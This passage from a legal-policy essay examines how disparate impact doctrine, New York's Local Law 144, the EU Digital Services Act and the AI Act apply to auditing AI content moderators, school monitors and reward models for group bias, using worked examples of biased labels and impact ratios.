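In some ways the doctrine works better for AI moderation than for hiring. Since *Wards Cove*, a plaintiff has had to name the particular practice that causes the gap, which is hard when a manager weighs an interview against a reference. A removal threshold is easier to name because it is a single number. Duke Power could not rerun fifteen years of hiring without its diploma rule, but a platform can rerun last month's posts with a different threshold and list every removal decision that would change.

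Validation also transfers well. A school could compare a monitor's alerts with what counsellors learned afterwards, although it would also have to check some pupils who triggered no alert.

The applicant pool has no clear counterpart. Bains explains that in employment law the right comparison is with people who were qualified and available for the job, not the population at large. For a moderator, the nearest equivalent of a qualified applicant is someone who writes a harmless post, but whether the post is harmless is the point in dispute. Pupils under a monitor don't apply for anything, and the equivalent of a qualified applicant would be a pupil in danger, but the school may never find out which pupils were in danger.

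With a reward model, the candidates are answers, and answers have no race or sex. An auditor could group them by the person who asked, by the people whose preferences trained the model, or by the people whom the answer describes. These groupings can give different results. For example, a reward model might mark down answers written in a dialect without marking down answers about the dialect's speakers.

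Business necessity is also hard to apply to platforms. A court can compare a hiring test with a warehouse job because the job exists independently of the test, but a platform writes the rules that its moderator enforces. If "enforcing our rules" counts as the purpose, almost any threshold will pass, including one set to please advertisers. An auditor would need the platform to state which harm a rule prevents, and to whom, before rejecting a threshold as unnecessary.

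### New York City's published impact ratios

New York City already requires something close to the first step for hiring software. Its Local Law 144 dates from 2021, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has been audited for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have been notified. The employer must post a summary with the impact ratios on its website, and penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

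The auditor calculates impact ratios by race or ethnicity, by sex, and by combinations of the two, normally from records of the tool in use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm and how to interpret the evidence. The calculations the law requires don't cover business necessity or alternatives.

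One sensible reason for the city's choice of measure, given in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), is that an auditor can calculate an impact ratio without knowing which candidates were good. The paper also warns that the ratio can mislead when used alone, because equal selection rates don't show that a tool judged qualifications correctly. A platform could publish the same figures for its moderator using only a log of its decisions with a group column, though it would have to say whether it was counting posts removed or posts kept.

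Some hiring tools give scores instead of a yes or no. For these, the city compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This is the closest existing rule to a test for reward models, but Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that it cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores.

Suppose a reward model scores 100 answers in standard English and 100 in a dialect. Half of each set scores 0. The other half scores 3.0 in standard English and 1.5 in the dialect. Exactly 50% of each set is above the overall median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. Yet the model predicts an 82% chance that people would prefer a high-scoring standard English answer to a high-scoring dialect answer. Comparing scores with the median is equally unhelpful for auditing a moderator that removes only the top-scoring 3% of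 posts, because almost all posts above the median stay up.

Enforcement has been weak. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A company blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the details. City officials had reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem, but the state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The city had received two complaints about hiring tools in two years, and when the auditors made 12 test calls to its complaint line, staff routed only three correctly. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including more reviews on its own initiative.

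Those 32 companies had all posted something, so the figures can't show how many employers use such tools and publish nothing. There may have been only two complaints because a rejected applicant sees one rejection and can't tell how the tool treated everyone else. Someone whose post is removed is in the same position, so a regulator who relies on complaints will probably be slow to learn of group disparities.

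Illinois has gone further than requiring publication. Since 1 January 2026, it has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI for them, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). At the federal level, by contrast, President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to abandon disparate impact wherever they can.

### Risk assessments under the EU's Digital Services Act

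The European Union's Digital Services Act, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess their "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover any actual or foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom notes that companies must also consider how their content moderation systems contribute to these risks.

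The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, so a school-monitoring company with fewer users doesn't have it. Covered companies must also take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, paying particular attention to effects on rights such as freedom of expression. They must publish their assessments and their independent auditors' reports.

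The Digital Services Act resembles disparate impact doctrine in its sequence of harm, justification and remedy, but it involves no calculation. AlgorithmWatch's *Making sense of the Digital Services Act* (2023) observed that the law names moderation systems as a factor without setting out a procedure for assessing them. A platform can discuss discrimination at length without publishing a removal rate for any group.

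The EU's annual reviews have not filled the gap. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) drew on assessments from 23 platforms and two search engines for the second review, published on 1 July 2026, but declined to judge whether any of these services complied or to call any of their measures good practice. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) had criticised the first review for withholding the same judgements, arguing that it added little to what companies, researchers and civil society groups had already published.

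### The AI Act's bias provisions

The EU's AI Act is more specific about how developers should look for bias. Article 10 covers the data behind "high-risk" systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires developers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Their data practices must also cover labelling and the assumptions they make about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This last requirement is very close to Burrows's question about hiring tests, and developers must address it before the system goes on sale. Article 10 sets no numerical limit on the gap between groups.

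These duties will take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The areas covered include education and employment, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, so some monitors of pupils and workers will probably qualify, depending on their exact purpose. Ordinary content moderation is not one of the listed areas. A system already on sale by the starting date is exempt until its design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

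One change that already applies is relevant to the missing group column. Since 27 July 2026, a new Article 4a has allowed companies to process sensitive personal data, such as users' ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in any AI system, including a moderator or a reward model. They may do so only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

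The article creates no obligation to test systems outside the high-risk list. It also bars other parties from accessing the sensitive data. An outside auditor may therefore have to rely on the company to run the group comparison and report the result.

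## The objection that the standard pushes decision-makers to count by race

New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to decide which firefighters to consider for promotion, and white firefighters did better on it than the others. The city risked a disparate impact suit if it kept the results, so it threw them out, even though this meant denying promotions, because of race, to people who had earned them. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a suit.

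Justice Antonin Scalia, who joined the majority, wrote in a separate opinion that disparate impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales" because employers have to look at the racial results of their policies and choose policies with those results in mind. He reasoned that if the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pass laws that make employers do so. The Office of Legal Counsel made this argument central to its opinion of 9 June 2026.

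A second premise of the objection is that nearly every job requirement puts some group at a disadvantage. The law professor Gail Heriot argues this in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020). Heriot has offered $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who can name a requirement that mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* quotes the offer, which no one had taken up when Heriot wrote.

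If Heriot is right, an employer can expect almost any hiring requirement to produce a gap, and proving the requirement necessary is expensive. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential requirements in the Uniform Guidelines for a study showing that a test predicts job performance. Adjusting hiring until the numbers match may be cheaper. A cautious employer will adopt a quota without any official demanding one, and will reject some applicants because of their race.

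Heriot's premise is less damaging to hiring law than it sounds. The offer covers a gap of any size against any group, and with dozens of religions and national origins, some group will nearly always do worse. A plaintiff, however, must show a gap too large to attribute to chance. On a big platform, even tiny gaps meet that test, so an auditor who relied on it alone would object to almost every rule.

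There is little evidence that employers respond to the standard by balancing. *Ricci* is a real example, but it involves only one city. In NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), EEOC chair Andrea Lucas says that companies began to hire and promote by race after 2020, and that some paid managers to hit diversity targets. She says this followed the public commitments companies made after the murder of George Floyd, so her account is little evidence that fear of disparate impact suits leads employers to balance.

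### The three limits in the 2026 opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel tightens each of the three steps of disparate impact doctrine, reading Title VII narrowly enough, in its view, to keep the statute constitutional. It does not say that all disparate impact liability is unconstitutional.

Under the Office's opinion, an employer could establish necessity by showing only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. The Office presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are job-related, although Duke Power lost *Griggs* over those two requirements. The Office explains *Griggs* by pointing to the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its new tests, which suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination. But the Court ruled against the company without finding that it intended to discriminate.

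From the initial complaint onwards, the plaintiff must show that the practice itself caused the gap, rather than another practice or conditions outside the company. For an AI moderator, this would mean separating the model's decisions from other causes, such as users reporting one group's posts more often. An auditor with access to the model could do that by running it on unreported posts.

The plaintiff must identify an alternative practice that serves the employer's purposes just as well at no greater cost. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the plaintiff loses. An AI moderator with a much smaller racial gap but slightly lower accuracy would not qualify.

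With these limits in place, unequal impact is only evidence of intent. The Office of Legal Counsel reasons that an employer who turns down an alternative with no drawbacks probably wanted the unequal result, while one who turns down a costlier alternative probably wanted to save money. The office borrows this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases that raise a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

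This would exclude most of the cases that Bains and Burrows care about, in which nobody intended the gap or knew of it. It might still allow some of Bains's argument about model multiplicity. If a company's engineers found an equally accurate, equally cheap model with a smaller gap and the company refused to use it, the refusal would look suspicious even under the Office's reasoning. A company that never searched for such a model could not have refused one, so the opinion weakens the incentive to search.

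The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the doctrine protects majority groups as fully as minorities, so an auditor should also check whether a moderator removes too many posts by white authors. The opinion does not challenge age discrimination law, because the Constitution treats classifications by age much less strictly than those by race. Its objection would therefore have little force against an audit of how often a monitor mistakes adults of different ages for children.

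### The federal retreat

In an executive order of 23 April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. The Justice Department repealed its Title VI disparate impact rules that December. In July 2026 the Education Department rescinded its own rule and will now treat a school policy that harms one group more than others as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Of these federal steps, this one bears most directly on AI monitors in schools.

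On 7 August 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to end all disparate impact claims and to modify obligations from past settlements, including two with car dealers. It will still bring cases of intentional discrimination in credit. The consumer finance and housing agencies have taken similar steps, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, by the advocacy group Free Press, also mentions a separate policy proposal to discourage AI companies from correcting algorithmic bias.

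The EEOC rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action on 30 June. In October it voted to rescind a 2012 document on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Its rescission of the Uniform Guidelines still appears to be pending. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC says in its summary that rescinding the Guidelines would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply them.

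The EEOC has also carried out its July proposal to end employers' yearly demographic reports. The reports covered companies with at least 100 employees and were broken down by ten job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The EEOC (2026) took comments on the proposal until 24 August and voted 2–1 on 8 December to drop the requirement. Lucas says the agency can still subpoena such figures when it investigates an employer. Kalpana Kotagal, who cast the dissenting vote, said at the meeting that discrimination would become harder to prove.

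One of the EEOC's reasons was that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate, which extends the objection from acting on group figures to collecting them. The FTC comes close to the same position. It lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect" methods and criticizes guessing people's race from their surnames and addresses, citing high error rates for minorities. The error rates are a fair complaint, but random errors in a proxy are more likely to hide a disparity than to create a false one.

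### The Montgomery County schools case

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, a dispute over admission to selective programmes at four middle schools in Maryland. After the district began considering poverty at applicants' schools, the share of Asian American pupils admitted fell. Parents sued in 2020. The district later moved to a lottery, but pupils from more affluent schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need higher test scores to enter it. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that the district calls the lottery colour-blind, while the parents say the district designed its policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils at Asian Americans' expense.

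The claim alleges intentional discrimination, but the appeals court upheld its dismissal because Asian American pupils still won a larger share of places than their share of the applicants. The Supreme Court will decide whether plaintiffs who challenge a neutral admissions policy must show that the targeted group won a smaller share of places than its share of the applicants.

Suppose that Asian American pupils make up 40% of applicants, and that a new policy cuts their share of places from 60% to 45%. They have lost a quarter of their places, but under the applicant-pool test they have suffered no harm, because their share of places still exceeds their share of applicants. The parents argue that this test lets a district set a racial target, meet it, and avoid any inquiry into its motives. Ilya Somin, a law professor whose wife was one of the lawyers for the plaintiffs in a similar Virginia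 case, agrees with them. In *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, Somin (2026) warns that the test would allow discrimination against any minority that is doing well.

An auditor faces the same choice of comparison after a platform adjusts its moderator. Suppose the removal rate for group B falls from 6% to 4%, while the rate for group A rises from 3% to 3.5%. Group A's authors still fare better than group B's, but worse than before. If the before-and-after comparison is enough to show harm, they have part of a complaint, though they would still have to prove intent. A ruling for the parents would revive their lawsuit without deciding whether the district discriminated. It would bind government bodies, including any school district that runs a monitor, and would affect private platforms only by analogy.

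### What survives the retreat

None of these federal steps repeals a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* notes that neither an agency nor the president can undo that. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not bind courts, and workers can still sue. States can also go further than federal law. New York recently amended its human rights law to state expressly that a neutral employment practice can be unlawful because of its effects, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Such state laws may face a challenge, because the executive order told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides them.

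A group of former EEOC leaders, including Burrows, published a rebuttal on 1 July, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. The former leaders point out that no other justice joined Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, and that the majority had already reconciled the two halves of Title VII. They add that since 1964 the statute has also covered practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the motive. They also say the Office offers no evidence that the doctrine makes employers base decisions on race.

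The best precedent for their side is *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), in which the Supreme Court extended disparate impact to the Fair Housing Act but set safeguards against racial quotas. The Court said that liability based on a statistical gap alone would raise serious constitutional questions. Under its safeguards, plaintiffs must prove what caused the gap, defendants must have room to explain their policies, and judges should be wary of ordering racial targets.

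The Office of Legal Counsel cites the same safeguards but makes them much stricter. The Court required an alternative that serves the defendant's "legitimate needs", while the Office requires one that serves them equally well, relying partly on *Wards Cove*. But the 1991 Act requires courts to apply the concept of an alternative as the law stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided. The Office also cites a 1988 opinion with similar wording, but only four justices supported that passage.

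Employers have had to plan before any court resolves this dispute. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), economists and lawyers advised companies to keep measuring disparities because private and state lawsuits remain possible. Labour economists had nonetheless seen fewer new clients ask for broad audits in recent years. Some lawyers and scholars see the opinion as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*.

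### Which changes to a moderator the objection reaches

The constitutional argument concerns laws that push people to discriminate, so it does not apply to a company that audits its moderator voluntarily. What the company does about a gap could still be disparate treatment. That depends on how the change uses race:

| Change to the moderator | Where race enters | Does the objection reach it? |
|---|---|---|
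| A more lenient threshold for group B's authors | The decision on each post | Yes |
| Extra removals of group A's posts until the rates match | The choice of posts to remove | Yes |
| A penalty in training for any gap between the groups | The model's weights | Probably |
| A more lenient threshold for posts in group B's dialect | A proxy for race | Depends on the reason |
| Better labels, or more training examples in the dialect | The search for errors | Only if the motive is racial balance |
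| Human review of every borderline post | The search for errors | Only if the motive is racial balance |

If a moderator scores posts from 0 to 1 and removes anything above 0.80, a platform could try to close the gap between groups A and B by raising the threshold to 0.90 for group B's authors. The moderator would then remove a sentence that scores 0.85 only if its author belongs to group A, which is plainly disparate treatment. In employment, the 1991 Act bans this kind of adjustment by forbidding different pass marks for different races. The same Act wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so Congress did not regard race-specific thresholds as an acceptable remedy.

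A platform whose threshold depended on the author's race would also give its critics evidence of the intent that was missing from the federal claim in *Newman*, although Section 230 might still protect the platform.

A platform can improve its labels without making its moderator use race. Suppose that labellers marked harmless posts in a dialect as abusive, and the platform pays people who know the dialect to relabel them. The retrained moderator applies one threshold to everybody and never receives the author's race. The platform used race only to find where its labels were wrong. Hiring the new labellers by race would be an ordinary Title VII problem, but the platform could avoid it by testing applicants' knowledge of the dialect, which would probably also produce better labels. A developer who wants a wider range of people to choose between answers for a reward model faces the same hiring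 issue.

The Office of Legal Counsel might not accept even this. In its view, a neutral change made to alter racial balance is intentional discrimination against whichever group loses by it. The platform's motive would then decide whether the relabelling was lawful. One test is whether the platform would want the new labels even if every speaker of the dialect were white. It would if the old labels were wrong, but a platform that kept adjusting its threshold until an impact ratio reached 0.8 could not claim that it would have made those changes anyway. The *Ricci* majority also allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Correcting labels before the next version of a moderator goes live looks more like designing a test than discarding its results.

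Moderation also differs from promotions and school places because a platform doesn't have to limit the number of posts it allows. New Haven had a limited number of promotions, so helping one candidate meant passing over another. When a moderator stops removing a harmless post by someone in group B, nobody in group A loses a post. If the change lets abuse through, it harms the people the abuse targets, who may belong to either group.

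The objection is strongest against an audit that sets a target for removal rates. In the earlier log, the moderator removed 60 of group B's 1,000 posts and 3% of group A's. Suppose that 12 of the 60 were mistakes. If better labels prevented all 12 and left group A's removals unchanged, group B's rate would fall to 4.8%. To pass the four-fifths rule on removals, it would have to be at most 3.75%, or 37 posts. The platform would have to leave up another 11 posts that broke its rules, and it would be doing so because of who wrote them. A company under legal pressure to meet that target would be tempted, much as New Haven was, to base its decisions on race.

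A training penalty is harder to classify. Developers give the model each author's group during training and penalise it when the groups' removal rates diverge. The finished model applies the same weights to every post and doesn't use race as an input, so identical posts are treated the same. But the developers chose those weights partly to produce a racial ratio, and a large enough penalty will reduce the model's accuracy to achieve that ratio. A penalty on unequal false-flag rates would be easier to defend because it targets mistakes. Developers could still satisfy it by wrongly flagging more posts from the group with the lower rate, and people in that group would then have good reason to say that the company had treated them worse to make the rates equal.

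## The objection that an algorithm passes the legal test too easily

Other critics think disparate impact law is too lenient on software. Once a plaintiff has shown a gap, the company has to justify its model, and it can nearly always do so by showing that the model predicts what it was built to predict. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, concluded that Title VII "would appear to bless" data mining, because courts and the Uniform Guidelines accept a practice whose results predict job performance, and data mining searches for exactly that kind of correlation. Barocas and Selbst made an exception only where there is a practical way to show that the correlations are spurious.

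A model can discriminate because it is accurate. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the EEOC, describes Evolv, a company that predicted which workers would quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors, but left it out because distance is also correlated with race in segregated cities. An employer who used it would have had a good defence, because it did help predict who would quit.

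A model can also discriminate because its predictions are wrong. In theory the law handles this case better, since a faulty model predicts poorly and has an obvious alternative, the same model with the fault repaired. But the fault may go undetected if the training data are biased, because the developers have no unbiased data to compare the model with, and "standard tests of validity will report good performance".

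### How biased labels pass validation

Suppose a platform tests its moderator on 1,000 posts, 800 in standard English and 200 in a dialect. In each set, one post in ten is really an attack on somebody. The platform's annotators, few of whom know the dialect, label all the attacks correctly but also mark 45 of the 180 harmless dialect posts as offensive. The platform has two moderators to choose from:

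| | Copies the annotators | Flags only real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English posts flagged | 80 of 800 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Dialect posts flagged | 65 of 200 (32.5%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Harmless dialect posts flagged | 45 of 180 (25%) | 0 of 180 |
| Agreement with the annotators' labels | 100% | 95.5% |
| Posts labelled offensive that it catches | 145 of 145 | 100 of 145 (69%) |

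The platform picks the first moderator because it scores better on the last two rows. If speakers of the dialect could challenge it under Title VII's three steps, they would easily show a gap. The difference between 10% and 32.5% is about eight standard deviations, and it fails the four-fifths rule whether they count posts removed or posts kept.

The speakers would then lose on necessity. The platform would point to its moderator's perfect agreement with the labels. Even a much worse moderator would have passed, because the Guidelines generally require only a statistically significant relationship between a test's scores and the measure of performance. If the speakers offered the second moderator as a less discriminatory alternative, the platform would answer that it misses 31% of offensive posts, a figure that includes the 45 mislabelled posts it got right. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's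 reading, which requires an alternative to work just as well, that answer would be enough for the platform to win.

The platform can use the necessity defence to justify the bias here because it trains and judges the moderator with the same labels. No real moderator copies its annotators perfectly, but the closer it comes to their view of the dialect, the better it scores. An auditor who compared false-flag rates using the same labels would also miss the bias, because the first moderator never flags a post that those labels mark as harmless.

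### Validating against different labels

An auditor can answer the objection most directly by validating the moderator against labels it did not learn from, made by the people its mistakes affect. The auditor could draw a random sample of dialect posts, both flagged and unflagged, and show them with the surrounding conversation to speakers of the dialect who can't see the original labels. If the speakers recognised all 45 harmless posts in the example as harmless, the first moderator's agreement with the labels on dialect posts would fall from 100% to 77.5%, and the second's would rise from 77.5% to 100%. The sample needs unflagged posts because the speakers may also recognise threats that the original annotators missed.

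Existing law gives a plaintiff some room to raise Burrows's question, whether the moderator measures what it is supposed to. The plaintiff could draw on what Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC, that a court should first ask whether the trait a model predicts matters to the job, and that an employer could be liable for choosing that trait carelessly. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should also check their measures of job performance for anything that unfairly alters a group's scores.

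New labels don't settle everything. Speakers of a dialect are better placed than outsiders to say whether a phrase is a greeting or a threat, but they will disagree about how cruel an insult must be before a platform removes it, because that is a matter of judgement. The targets of the posts have as good a claim to be consulted as the people who wrote them. A platform could also choose a lenient panel, so the auditor should decide who qualifies before anyone labels a post, and should publish how often the panel's members disagreed.

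### Making the company explain its model

The law professor Pauline Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, rejects Barocas and Selbst's conclusion about Title VII but agrees that the doctrine, as courts have applied it, is "a poor fit". The doctrine worked best against written tests and seniority rules, where the practice was easy to identify and the employer had a stated reason for it. A data model often comes with only correlations and no stated reason. One study found that employees who had installed a new web browser stayed longer in their jobs than those who used the preinstalled one, for reasons that are unclear. Kim argues that if "job related" means only "correlated with something about the job", the test is a tautology, because any reasonably built model will pass.

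Kim would make the employer prove that neither the data nor the way it built the model has biased the results. The employer would also have to explain what the model measures, and a correlation that nobody can interpret would not be a defence. Plaintiffs could show a gap by running the model on its own training data, without arguing about which labour market to use for comparison. These changes would suit moderation well, because the platform would have to show that its labels were sound, instead of speakers of the dialect having to prove them wrong.

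Another of Kim's proposals suits content moderation badly. To encourage employers to audit themselves, Kim would accept a biased model if the selection process as a whole produced equal results across groups. On a platform, human reviewers might restore enough of group B's posts on appeal to make the final removal rates equal. But group B's authors would still have had to appeal, and a post restored after three days has usually lost its readers.

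Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017) develop the demand for an explanation in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, a mock court opinion about an animal police force that hires using a model that predicts officers' scores on a performance index. In the court's example, two carnivores have real scores of 100 and 200, and two herbivores have 50 and 150. The model predicts 150 for both carnivores and 100 for both herbivores. These predictions are right on average for each group but contain no information beyond the animal's diet, so the model ranks the better herbivore below the worse carnivore. The court holds that the police must show that the model works and explain why.

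The opinion cites a precedent from 1997. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, said it would treat a variable in a credit score as justified if the variable was statistically related to loan performance and had "an understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness.

In the mock case, everyone accepts that the training data are accurate, so the ruling addresses proxies but not bad labels. A platform whose moderator learned from bad labels can explain that the moderator flags a phrase because annotators found it offensive. The explanation requirement would expose the labeling error only if the platform also had to explain how the phrase harms anyone.

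### Secrecy and missing information

In a 2021 article on automated hiring, the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa argued that opaque algorithms and trade secrecy obstruct disparate impact claims, and she proposed mandatory audits. Someone challenging an AI moderator would face the same obstacle, since a platform could claim that its labels, thresholds and training data are trade secrets.

One reply is that human decisions are even harder to inspect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, point out that the ambiguity of human decisions often makes it extraordinarily hard to know whether anyone has discriminated. Yunsieg Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, go further. They argue that the scholarly consensus "has it backwards" and that, when one group does worse than another, disparate impact law suits algorithms better than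 it suits the human decision-makers it was designed for.

Their three reasons are that an algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, that investigators can rerun it with altered inputs, and that it is a single process, whereas a manager's decision mixes rules, moods and office culture. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court found no common practice behind the choices of thousands of store managers. By contrast, the judge in Derek Mobley's case described Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy" in 2025 and gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action.

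Kim and Eisler blame the shortage of successful lawsuits on missing information. Rejected applicants see only their own results and often don't know that an algorithm screened them. The essay proposes letting testers sue after sending in made-up applications, making companies report outcomes by group, and giving regulators a right to see aggregate results. The reporting duty would be modelled on the yearly workforce report that the EEOC has now voted to drop. The essay also faults Ajunwa's proposal for assuming that the discrimination has already been detected. That criticism seems unfair, because a compulsory audit is one way to detect it.

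Testers could also audit AI moderators by posting the same message from matched accounts, once in standard English and once in a dialect. A federal court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that using fictitious profiles for an audit does not violate the main federal computer crime law just because it breaks a site's terms of service.

Kim and Eisler are convincing about how to show a gap, but less so about justification. They say a company that can't interpret its model will struggle to prove necessity. But Pauline Kim and *Incomprehensible Discrimination* present much the same rule as a change that courts ought to make, and Barocas and Selbst read the Guidelines as accepting a correlation alone. In the worked example, even a plaintiff with every label and log in the platform's files would have found 100% agreement, because the files don't record what the dialect posts meant to the people who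 wrote and read them.

The essay also calls less discriminatory alternatives routine for algorithms, because a company can drop a variable, retrain on better data or use a simpler model. But King and Wang (2024) report that no plaintiff appears ever to have persuaded a court that an alternative served the employer's interest in making valid selections efficiently. Most plaintiffs lack the money, data and expertise to design one, and access to the model would give them only the data. An auditor with a platform's cooperation is much better placed, because the platform's engineers can build and test alternatives.

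### What an impact ratio leaves out

Many programmers know disparate impact only as a ratio. In 2015, computer scientists defined a dataset as having "disparate impact" if the minority's rate of good outcomes was at most 0.8 times the majority's. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that their field then mistook this ratio for the legal doctrine. Under the Guidelines, a low ratio is evidence that certain agencies consider in employment cases, but under the 2015 definition it is enough to establish disparate impact in any kind of decision about any two groups.

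It also changed the comparison group, because the four-fifths rule divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group, which may not be the majority's. Suppose a platform leaves up 80% of the majority's posts, 75% of group B's and 98% of a small group C's. Group B's ratio is 0.94 against the majority, which passes the 0.8 threshold, but 0.77 against group C, which fails.

The 0.8 threshold has spread through free software for testing models. Watkins and colleagues count at least 600,000 downloads of such toolkits by February 2022, though well over half were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, which they praise for suggesting no threshold. Another toolkit, Aequitas, passes any system whose ratio falls between 0.8 and 1.25, and applies the same limits to other measures, such as false-flag rates. Many of the toolkits also include a technique that alters the data so that the ratio meets the threshold.

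An impact ratio leaves out what caused the gap, whether the company can justify it, and what the company could do instead. Imagine three platforms that each remove 3% of group A's posts and 6% of group B's. On the first, hostile users report group B's posts more often, and the moderator checks only reported posts. On the second, the annotators misread group B's dialect. On the third, a few organised accounts in group B post threats all day. The ratio is the same on all three, but the first platform should change which posts it checks, the second should replace its labels, and the third may have nothing to fix.

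Watkins and colleagues go too far in calling the ratio irrelevant to a legal finding, since they also say that courts simply give significance tests more weight. The ratio is still a reasonable way to decide where to look first, and dividing by the best-treated group's rate fixes one of its faults. But calculating it is only part of the first step in disparate impact doctrine.

*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, surveyed 75 state and federal bills on AI discrimination and found that over 80% regulated the outputs of AI systems by requiring companies to test, audit, report or adjust them. The chapter repeats the worry that companies will prove necessity too easily, and adds that once AI is everywhere, a plaintiff may find it hard to argue that a system without AI would work as well.

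Its thesis, however, is about the Constitution. It argues that courts should adopt a narrow reading of *Ricci* and the 2023 Supreme Court decision against race-conscious university admissions, so that the law can correct neutral-looking systems whether people or machines run them. It argues for this rather than a special exception for AI. The popularity of such bills is a weak reason for a court to change its reading of the Constitution.

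Regulating results can also leave the original fault in place. In 2022 the Justice Department accused Meta of showing adverts for housing in mostly Black areas disproportionately to Black users. Meta agreed to add a second algorithm that rebalances who sees the adverts. A platform that treated its AI moderator the same way could equalise removal rates without learning that its labels were wrong.

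### Why self-assessment is not enough

Some laws make companies assess the risks of their own systems. Nahmias and Perel (2021), in *The Oversight of Content Moderation by AI*, examined two, the US Algorithmic Accountability Act proposed in 2019 and the EU's data protection regulation. Neither made companies publish any part of their assessments, and the US bill gave individuals no right to notice or a hearing. Nahmias and Perel would require periodic reassessment, publication and public comment.

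Even with those changes, Nahmias and Perel consider self-assessment too weak for AI moderation, because much of the harm falls on people outside the company. When a moderator removes a legitimate post, its author loses a chance to speak and everyone else loses a chance to read it. Readers can hardly complain, because in a personalised feed they can't tell whether a missing post was taken down or ranked too low to appear. Nahmias and Perel therefore want outsiders to audit removals as well.

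Europe's Digital Services Act has since introduced independent audits, but an outside auditor can still approve a platform's procedures without learning whose posts the platform removes. To measure the loss to readers, the auditor would also need to know how many people usually see similar posts. Mistakenly removing one post that would have reached 50,000 people may do more damage than mistakenly removing 45 that would have reached a dozen each, but a count of removals makes the damage look 45 times smaller.

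## The view that wrong decisions should be compared, not removals

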